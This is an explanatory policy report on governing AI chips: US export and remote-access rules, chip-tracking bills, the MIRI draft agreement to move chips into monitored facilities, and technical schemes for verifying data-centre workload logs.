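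Cloud companies and trade groups objected that the checks would be expensive and would push honest foreign customers towards non-US providers, while criminals would use false identities or intermediaries. They also argued that the definition of a reportable model was vague, and that providers often cannot see what a customer is training and have promised not to look. These were the more serious objections to the reporting duty, because the number of chips a customer rents does not show whether the resulting model would be good at hacking. The proposal stalled, and its AI part lost much of its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

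BIS put a customer check into force in January 2026, this time as a condition for buying chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions.

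Several of these conditions protect supply in the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau, for example, may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. Others limit how the buyer uses its own chips. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The facility that receives the chips must also "manage and limit" the computing it rents out, including for training and inference.

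A Chinese company that imports H200s under such a licence owns them but cannot freely rent them out. The conditions in the rule's preamble do not cap the size of the models the company trains for itself. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities outside China and Macau, so the company would find it harder to get the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

The rules may now affect few buyers. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's 4 December 2026 report for Bloomberg.

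### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS (2026) announced a broader rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 15 November. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but its details could still change because BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

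The central provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, including those run by US operators. BIS decides on applications case by case.

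**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96**

The 758th H100 therefore takes a data centre over the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

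At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about five months and California's 10^26 in a little over four years. A restricted company that stays just below the limit can therefore train a substantial model, but would need years to match the largest runs.

The limit is low by the standards of earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has now formally rescinded, let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt if they used as much power per chip as the Amazon cluster in the first section.

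TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Under the formula, a restricted company with 750 H100s could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in five years without reaching the limit, while one with 800 would exceed it on the first day.

#### Linked sites and companies behind the customer

The limit applies to a customer's combined capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the customer's chips among several linked buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the link can be physical or digital. If a restricted company rents 400 H100s in one city and 400 in another and runs them as a single pool, all 800 count toward the limit.

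Law firms differ on how to count capacity when several restricted companies rent from the same data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access by restricted companies, in the plural, which suggests that the chips of two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would be counted together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as capacity for one such company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A cautious operator would add together the capacity rented by all restricted companies.

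A customer based outside China, such as a Dutch company, is still a restricted company if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. The rule can also apply to a customer with no Chinese owner if it trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in training one or supplies one to it. An operator may therefore need to know what its customer will do with the finished model, which it cannot learn from the customer's ownership records or the number of chips.

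#### What suppliers have to check

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which the regulations define to include awareness that such use is highly probable. The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A foreign data centre that keeps its customer list secret may therefore struggle to buy more chips.

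Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit restricted use and resale and give the data centre rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It advises lenders to add export compliance to their covenants and to the events that count as a default. Loan terms had little to do with the jobs run on the chips, but lenders that follow this advice will have a reason to care about those jobs.

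#### Existing customers and the recommender exception

A data centre that was already providing restricted companies with this much computing has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The transition provision also does not define "significant" computing power, though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

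BIS made one exception based on what the chips compute. No licence is needed if restricted companies use them only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception covers systems designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest things, not systems that generate new text, images or software. Katten warns that the rule's preamble appears to contradict the exception, because it gives operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

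If the exception holds, a data centre in Japan would not need a licence to let a Chinese retailer use 1,000 H100s to rank products, but it would need one if the retailer trained a chatbot on the same chips. The chips' owner, location and capacity are the same in both cases, so the operator would have to know which programs the retailer was running to determine whether it needed a licence.

#### The older control and the five countries

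BIS also announced a broad reading of the 2023 control, under which chips are "for" a restricted company if that company bought them indirectly or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing. The number of chips does not matter under this reading. A data centre with 100 H100s could fall under the 2023 control if a Chinese firm uses 60 of them, although they are far below the new limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 800 to the same firm without reaching 50 percent, but it would exceed the new limit.

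BIS maintains that the older control always meant this, and it encourages companies that broke it to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, since many companies had understood that they could rent out computing legally. Their confusion is understandable because, according to Crowell & Moring, BIS's guidance earlier in 2026 had, "until further notice", not required genuine data-centre operators to stop their ongoing use of advanced chips.

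A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, a new licence requirement also applies to exports to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

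The new end-use control does not apply to chips in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the wording does not cover computing that a Chinese company rents there. The rule therefore does not limit which training runs a US company can do at home. But the company needs a licence if its data centre in Europe provides too much computing to restricted customers.

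### Why chips that stay in place can need a licence

The export regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user there, so a transfer can happen without anyone moving or selling the chips.

Suppose a Norwegian company bought 2,000 used H100s from a bankrupt cloud provider in 2025 and rents them to universities. In 2027 it agrees to rent 900 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. The chips are still subject to US regulations because they contain US technology. The subsidiary is a restricted company, and providing it with 900 chips is a restricted end use because their combined total processing performance is 14.2 million. Switching the chips from a permitted use to a restricted one is a transfer, which the Norwegian company makes by giving the new customer access. It needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and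 Security, even though it never bought anything from Nvidia and had no part in the original export.

WilmerHale also reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that took no part in importing it. The legal owner may therefore not be the only party that has to comply. If an investment vehicle owns the chips and another firm operates them, the operator is more likely to know about a new customer and to change how the chips are used.

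The Norwegian company owns the chips throughout. It can keep serving the universities, train its own models or sell the chips to an ordinary local buyer, but it needs the US government's permission for one valuable use. A private seller could hardly have imposed this limit, since a contractual restriction usually doesn't bind a later buyer.

The penalties are heavier than ordinary contract damages. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. Fines may be difficult to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, but BIS can restrict the company's access to further US technology, which matters to any data centre operator that wants the next generation of chips.

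It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items. The rule fits that wording better as a limit on what people do with a chip than as a limit on selling a service from a data centre abroad. WilmerHale stresses that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS once thought it needed new legislation. The rule binds owners in the meantime, and any constitutional limits are a separate issue.

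### Remote-access and chip-tracking bills in Congress

The bill that BIS supported is the Remote Access Security Act. Kasanmascheff writes that it would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when that access could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, without having to argue that renting installed chips to a new customer counts as a transfer. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill, and the House has passed it, according to the Associated Press (2026). It had not become law by early December 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

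Similar provisions may become law sooner through the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three other chip measures in the bill, according to Eastland, who cites people familiar with the talks. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely accessing advanced chips in overseas data centres. It would also block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

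The second measure, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips that leave the United States. A location check can estimate where a chip is from how long its signals take to reach known servers, but it does not reveal which job the chip is running. The act would therefore help the government find chips smuggled into China, but it would do much less to detect a Chinese company that rents chips in a declared data centre in Malaysia.

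Neither measure was law when Eastland reported on them. The defence package still had to pass Congress, which has passed one every year for more than half a century, and the administration could still press for changes. Political conditions favour tighter controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from both parties after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

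Nvidia had joined other companies in arguing that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia told smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to install its Fleet Intelligence program, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. These customers may therefore have to accept tracking under Nvidia's terms even if Congress does not pass the Chip Security Act.

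## Proposals to keep private ownership but move chips into monitored facilities

In general, a US company can train a model of any size on its own chips in the US without asking the government first. Some researchers want to limit such training while leaving the chips in private hands. The most detailed proposal is a draft international agreement from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. MIRI is the non-profit whose thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP appeared in the first section. No state has adopted the agreement, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the political will for it does not exist. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

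The agreement is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would organise the inspections. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of destroying existing chips and making no new ones. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its hardware. They chose monitoring instead because they think it is feasible and would let people keep using today's AI.

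### Which training runs an owner could still start

Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, but they think governments could still prevent large modifications.

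The ban would have covered the training of models that companies were giving away in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. An owner could keep running both models on its chips but could not train a new one with that much compute.

Suppose a company in Texas wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which is in the middle band. Before it starts, the Technical Body must receive an estimate of the total computation and access to all the training code and data. Two inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the Technical Body can request copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if the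 model shows worrying abilities. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the facility.

The Texan company would therefore need a Chinese official's consent to train a medium-sized model on its own chips, and a company in Shanghai would need an American official's. Scher and colleagues want this because neither government would trust the other's word. They also allow exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. For these purposes, the Technical Body could authorise runs above 10^24 and normally approve runs in the middle band.

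These rules apply wherever the run takes place. A company with 16 H100s could keep them in its own office, outside any monitored facility, but the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so the company would need approval to train for two weeks. Article VIII of the draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, so even a short run could be illegal if it tested a prohibited method.

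### Which chips would have to move

Article V requires every covered chip cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on jobs together over a network.

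The company in the first section, with two servers of eight H100s each, is exactly at the limit and could keep them. A third server in the same building would put it over. Owners of newer chips would reach the limit with far fewer of them. The draft sets it at a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184, 16 times the H100's. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a single server with eight of them would total 288,000 and count as a covered cluster. The limit also applies to memory. An H200 computes no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the limit.

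Under Appendix D.2 of the draft, whether chips must move depends on the size of their cluster. Chips in data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay in place if the operators can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips, so most chips would probably not move. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must move to a manageable number of larger sites. The appendix has no separate rule for clusters between those sizes, which would presumably stay if inspectors could secure the building.

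Under such a proposal, a university that owns 400 H100s would send them to a larger data centre, and its researchers would log in over the network. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That reasoning is fair for the researchers, but the university would lose more because it would no longer possess its chips. It would have paid for a machine room it could not use for them, and another firm could disconnect them. If it had borrowed money to buy the chips, it might also need the lender's consent to move them.

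The draft suggests several kinds of compensation but does not guarantee any. A government could buy the chips outright, or it could let the owner keep them and offer an inducement such as subsidised electricity. Cheap electricity would be a poor substitute for the income a company expected from a model it is no longer allowed to train. The government could also buy broken chips at a lower price and have them destroyed under supervision so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues also mention the US government's power to take private property if it pays appropriate compensation.

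Large clusters come first in the timetable because they can reach the thresholds fastest. Scher and colleagues calculate the times below for 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
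| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in an afternoon, so monitoring of its site would have to begin on the first day. The owner of a single H100 would need 32 years for the same run, and the draft does not require registration in that case.

The timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which conflicts with Article V's requirement that states register all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities within 120 days. Scher and colleagues recognise that large sites may need extra buildings and power before they can take in everyone else's chips, but that a slower schedule gives governments more opportunity to hide chips.

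### What an owner could do with chips in a monitored facility

The owner would keep title to the chips and could run existing models, do work unrelated to AI, rent the chips out or sell them, but each of these rights would come with conditions.

A sale or a move between buildings would need 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. The draft sets a presumption of approval for sales within the coalition and of refusal for sales outside it. Governments would keep a register of every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Honoré's account of ownership includes the right to use a thing up, but under the draft an owner would need supervision to dispose of a broken chip from a covered cluster.

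Even the right to own chips depends on the owner's country. Article I reserves the ownership and operation of potentially dangerous AI chips for members of the agreement. A company in a non-member country could not expect to buy more chips. It might still rent them in a member country, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could forbid that too.

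Article VII provides for continuous checks on how the owner uses its chips, ranging from resident inspectors to declarations of each job. The Technical Body could also limit the speed of the chips, the connections between them or the precision of their calculations. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a cluster with slow connections could run a finished model but be unable to train a new one. A company that owns 1,000 H100s might then lose much of the capability it paid for.

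If the available methods could not give enough assurance that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. A company that had done nothing wrong and only served customers with an old model could lose its income because the inspectors' tools were not good enough. The draft allows different treatment for different sites. A military data centre might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, while a site that once trained leading models might get closer attention.

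Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already places inspectors in private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. These examples are good evidence that continuous inspection is compatible with private ownership, but weaker evidence that it would work for computers, because a data centre, unlike a power plant, does not do the same job every day.

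The head of the Technical Body could also lower the 16-chip limit immediately if they thought waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

### Why the chips would have to be gathered at all

Moving a university's chips makes sense only if inspectors cannot check them where they are, which Scher and colleagues believe is the case today. An on-chip mechanism could in principle report a chip's activity from the owner's building, but current chips probably have security flaws that would let the owner defeat it, and the owner could also decline to install the firmware containing it. Inspectors therefore need physical access, and they cannot keep a continuous presence at thousands of small sites.

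*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists consolidating chips in a small number of registered data centres as one way to keep track of them, alongside others such as shipment records, location hardware and periodic inspections. Scher and colleagues consider consolidation necessary for now. They reject a voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse to join, and because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also reject monitoring only new chips, because the existing stock could still be large enough for a dangerous training run even if it became a small share of the total.

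How long the chips would need to stay in monitored facilities depends on progress with on-chip mechanisms. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. That estimate is for governments that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Producing new chips with the mechanisms built in might take another four years. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about retrofitting existing chips, which they think would take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

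On these figures, the university would have to wait three to nine years before on-chip monitoring could replace the monitored building. Even then, Article V does not give the university a right to take its chips back. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress that would shorten the estimate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program has since made chips easier to locate, but inspectors would also need to check the jobs the chips run.

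Gathering the chips would also make it easier for other countries to watch them and, if a government broke the agreement, to disable them.

### The Compute Pause Button and other proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits on chip use into the hardware. Its proposal, the Compute Pause Button, includes chips with a built-in cap on computation, chips that work only with a valid licence, and fixed sets of chips that cannot join a larger cluster. A global registry, checks on buyers, export controls and limits on chip production would support these measures.

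If the hardware worked as intended, an owner could keep its chips in its own building, but the chips would be unable to complete a training run above the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. They took most of the mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so the two proposals are not independent. The proposals are also compatible, because governments could use monitored buildings until the hardware was ready.

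The proposals differ more in scale. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite common regulatory figures of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. Reaching that speed at 8-bit precision would take about 50,000 H100s, more than 3,000 times MIRI's limit. A rule at that level would affect a few very large companies and no universities.

Governments could also leave private chips where they are and press each other to regulate their use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each country have its own regulator, which could approve training runs in advance and collect usage reports from data centres. An international agency would certify the regulators, and countries without a certified one could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.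 Private companies would still own their chips but might lose the most valuable use of them to this project.

The most prominent proposal of 2026 is Plan A, from *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. All chips would then go to secure data centres that both sides could audit.

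Under the rules described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a company that bought chips would have to register, accept inspections, and get permission to resell the chips. A data centre that trained models would have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove which code it was running. Eventually, either government could stop the chips from running at any time.

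An owner could train more under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Plan A lets capabilities increase gradually under a rising ceiling, while the MIRI draft aims to stop them from advancing until the danger has passed. But from 2030, Plan A would ban companies from training new models in order to release their weights publicly.

Employees of the AI companies have asked for something much less specific. Their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter shows that many people in the industry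 want governments to be able to slow AI development, but it leaves open whether chip monitoring would be one of the tools, so signing it does not imply support for monitored facilities.

The US remote-access rule limits which customers a data centre abroad can serve, and the proposed Chip Security Act would help the government locate exported chips. Neither would require owners to move their chips.

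### Whether the 16-chip limit is too low

Nobody could train a leading model on 16 H100s, and even 64 would need about 50 years to perform 10^26 operations. A critic might conclude that the limit should be several times higher.

Scher and colleagues, however, set the cluster limit to match a training ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP. An owner with 64 H100s could reach that total in six months without anyone watching. Anyone who wants a much higher cluster limit therefore has to defend a higher ceiling on training or explain how inspectors would notice a six-month run in an unmonitored building.

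A higher ceiling may be reasonable, since people have used models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP for years without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict the size at which models become dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

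The same trend would undermine the 16-chip limit. To give the same protection as a limit of 16 H100s does today, it would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The draft restricts research on training methods partly to prevent this. If the restriction worked, 16 chips would be a stricter limit than experience with current models seems to require. But the research restriction is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, so there is a serious possibility that it would fail and 16 chips would soon be too many.

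### Hobbyists, universities and cheaper chips

Few individuals own anything close to a covered cluster. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that a few old gaming consoles would not add up to one. Universities and start-ups are much more likely to exceed the limit, since one eight-chip B200 server is enough. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But a computer science department that studies how to train general-purpose models more efficiently might have to stop that research as well as move its chips to a monitored facility.

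The argument from price also becomes weaker over time. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, the capacity of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The agreement could last for decades, and a fixed limit might eventually cover a powerful home workstation. The Technical Body could raise the limit, but Scher and colleagues expect it might have to be lowered instead, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

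Plan A would deal with consumer hardware separately. It estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. But it says governments might have to act if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The options would be tradable quotas or redesigned chips that cannot train AI. Ordinary users would not need a licence, but they might pay more for a computer or own one that could do less.

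### Whether gathered chips would be easier to seize

A government could take over private chips more easily if it already had inspectors in the building and a list of the chips' serial numbers. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that other countries could quickly disable chips gathered in monitored facilities. The version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has "destroy" where theirs has "disable".

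A private company that had followed every rule could also lose all its chips in monitored facilities if its government decided to leave the agreement. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either hand all its covered clusters over to control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable.

The objection applies less to the largest owners, because their data centres are already easy to find and the draft leaves their chips in place. The extra risk falls mostly on small owners, whose chips would move from many scattered buildings to a few known ones.

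Scher and colleagues respond to the broader worry about government power by arguing that, if companies continue to race, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest that multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. Having both American and Chinese inspectors present would make it difficult for either government to use a monitored facility for secret training, but it would not stop a government from expelling the foreign inspectors and seizing the chips on its own territory.

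Plan A aims to spread power more widely, and it projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing capacity. Astral Codex Ten, which defends the plan, concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the rest.

### Limits on computers that people own

The most general objection is that governments should not decide what people may compute on their own machines. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* is by a specialist in training and inference workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while protecting other users' privacy and freedom, and concluded that there probably was none and that the history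 of computing offers no meaningful precedent. The writer still accepts some controls on the supply and use of chips.

Astral Codex Ten compares chip rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and most people who do not make or sell the drugs hardly notice. The blog guesses that Plan A would make AI chips a few percent more expensive and move the industry from about average to the 95th percentile in regulatory burden. It also notes that the January 2026 export rule drew little protest, though it already made sellers check their customers, certify the physical security of customers' sites and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing.

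That rule is a limited precedent because it covers chips bound for China and Macau and does not restrict what an American company can run at home. The comparison with medicines is more persuasive for the parts of these proposals that require registration and secure storage, since inspectors can count chips much as they count pills. But under Article VII of the MIRI draft, inspectors would also have to determine what each program was doing, and if they could not, the owner would have to turn its chips off.

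## Recording the jobs and checking that the record is true

To know what the chips in a monitored facility have computed, inspectors need a workload log, which is a record of which jobs ran on which chips and when. They also need a way to check whether the operator has falsified it. Researchers have designed a procedure and tested parts of it, mostly on single chips or in simulation. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a whole data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

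### What goes into a workload log

Suppose an operator logs a 72-hour job on 512 H100s, which makes 36,864 chip-hours. At 50 percent utilisation an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the job could have performed about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would have required approval in advance if the job trained a model, but not if the chips spent those three days answering customers' questions with an existing model. The log therefore also has to include what the job was, which is the part an operator would have a reason to lie about.

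An inspector can test that statement only if someone has kept the material needed to repeat the job. For a training run, this means the code, data, settings and some checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. For inference, it means the model, questions and answers.

The operator would not want to hand over any of these files, so it keeps them and gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the inspectors later ask for a file, they can hash it themselves and check whether it is the one the operator originally hashed.

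Hashing stops an operator from rewriting an entry after learning that inspectors want to check it, but only if the inspectors receive the hashes before they choose their sample. The operator can still invent an entry before hashing it.

### Where the entries come from and who could falsify them

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and billing records | Which account used which chips, and when | What the program really computed | The operator, which administers the scheduler |
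| Chip counters | How busy a chip was, its memory use, power draw and temperature | Which model or data it was working on | Whoever controls the software that reads them, usually the operator |
| Network taps | The data that passed between machines | Work inside a group of chips that has no tap | The tap's maker; anyone who can tamper with it or route data around it |
| Power meters | When chips were busy, and the rhythm of their work | The exact number of operations, or their purpose | Anyone who can tamper with the meter; the operator, by changing how its jobs draw power |

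*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and classes scheduler and billing records, which already exist, as deployable now. These records are good evidence about a cloud customer, who cannot edit them, but poor evidence about the cloud company itself or a firm that runs its own data centre, because those companies write their own records.

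Chip counters have the same weakness. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that an operator could report made-up readings or old readings from a permitted job.

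*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses at length devices outside the chip, some of which inspectors could add to existing data centres. One is the network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. To use taps, engineers would divide the site into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips and let each group communicate only through tapped cables. Each tap would send the inspectors hashes of the traffic, while the operator stored the traffic itself. The inspectors could later pick a few minutes at random, and the operator would have to produce data matching the hashes from that period and show which job it came from.

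Taps suit inference because questions and answers contain little text. Training needs much faster links, so either the taps would have to keep up with those links or each group of chips would have to be as large as the whole training cluster.

A power meter is simpler. Inspectors can own it and clamp it around a cable, and its readings do not pass through the operator's software. But the inspectors have to get into the building and make sure that nobody moves the meter.

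Inspectors might also test a chip directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what they could learn without trusting the chip or the computer that houses it. They would time known calculations and memory accesses. Other work on the chip changes how long these take, so the timings may reveal that a chip is busy when the log lists it as idle, but not what it is doing.

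Employees are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, neither of which needs new technology. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chip-hours out of a log would probably require several engineers to keep quiet. How well these methods work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and an outside inspector can hardly estimate either in advance.

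### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Most later designs build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A chip taking part in a large training run holds an up-to-date piece of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes having the chip's firmware briefly pause it at random moments, copy that piece to the owner's storage and record a hash of it. The hash would go into memory that only the firmware can write to, or to a server the inspectors trust.

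An inspector can't interpret such a snapshot on its own. But it contains millions or billions of numbers, and a particular combination of program, data and settings almost inevitably produces them. Shavit would therefore require the owner to keep a "training transcript" for every model, containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to supply the transcript that leads to it. A dishonest owner would have to invent a different, innocent training run that produces exactly the same numbers. Shavit thinks this would plausibly be very difficult, but does not prove it.

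Inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips, or have them brought to a neutral site. They would check each serial number, read the hashes and look for damage, because most attacks on a chip's firmware protections leave physical marks. The number of chips to inspect in each period is:

**s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)))**

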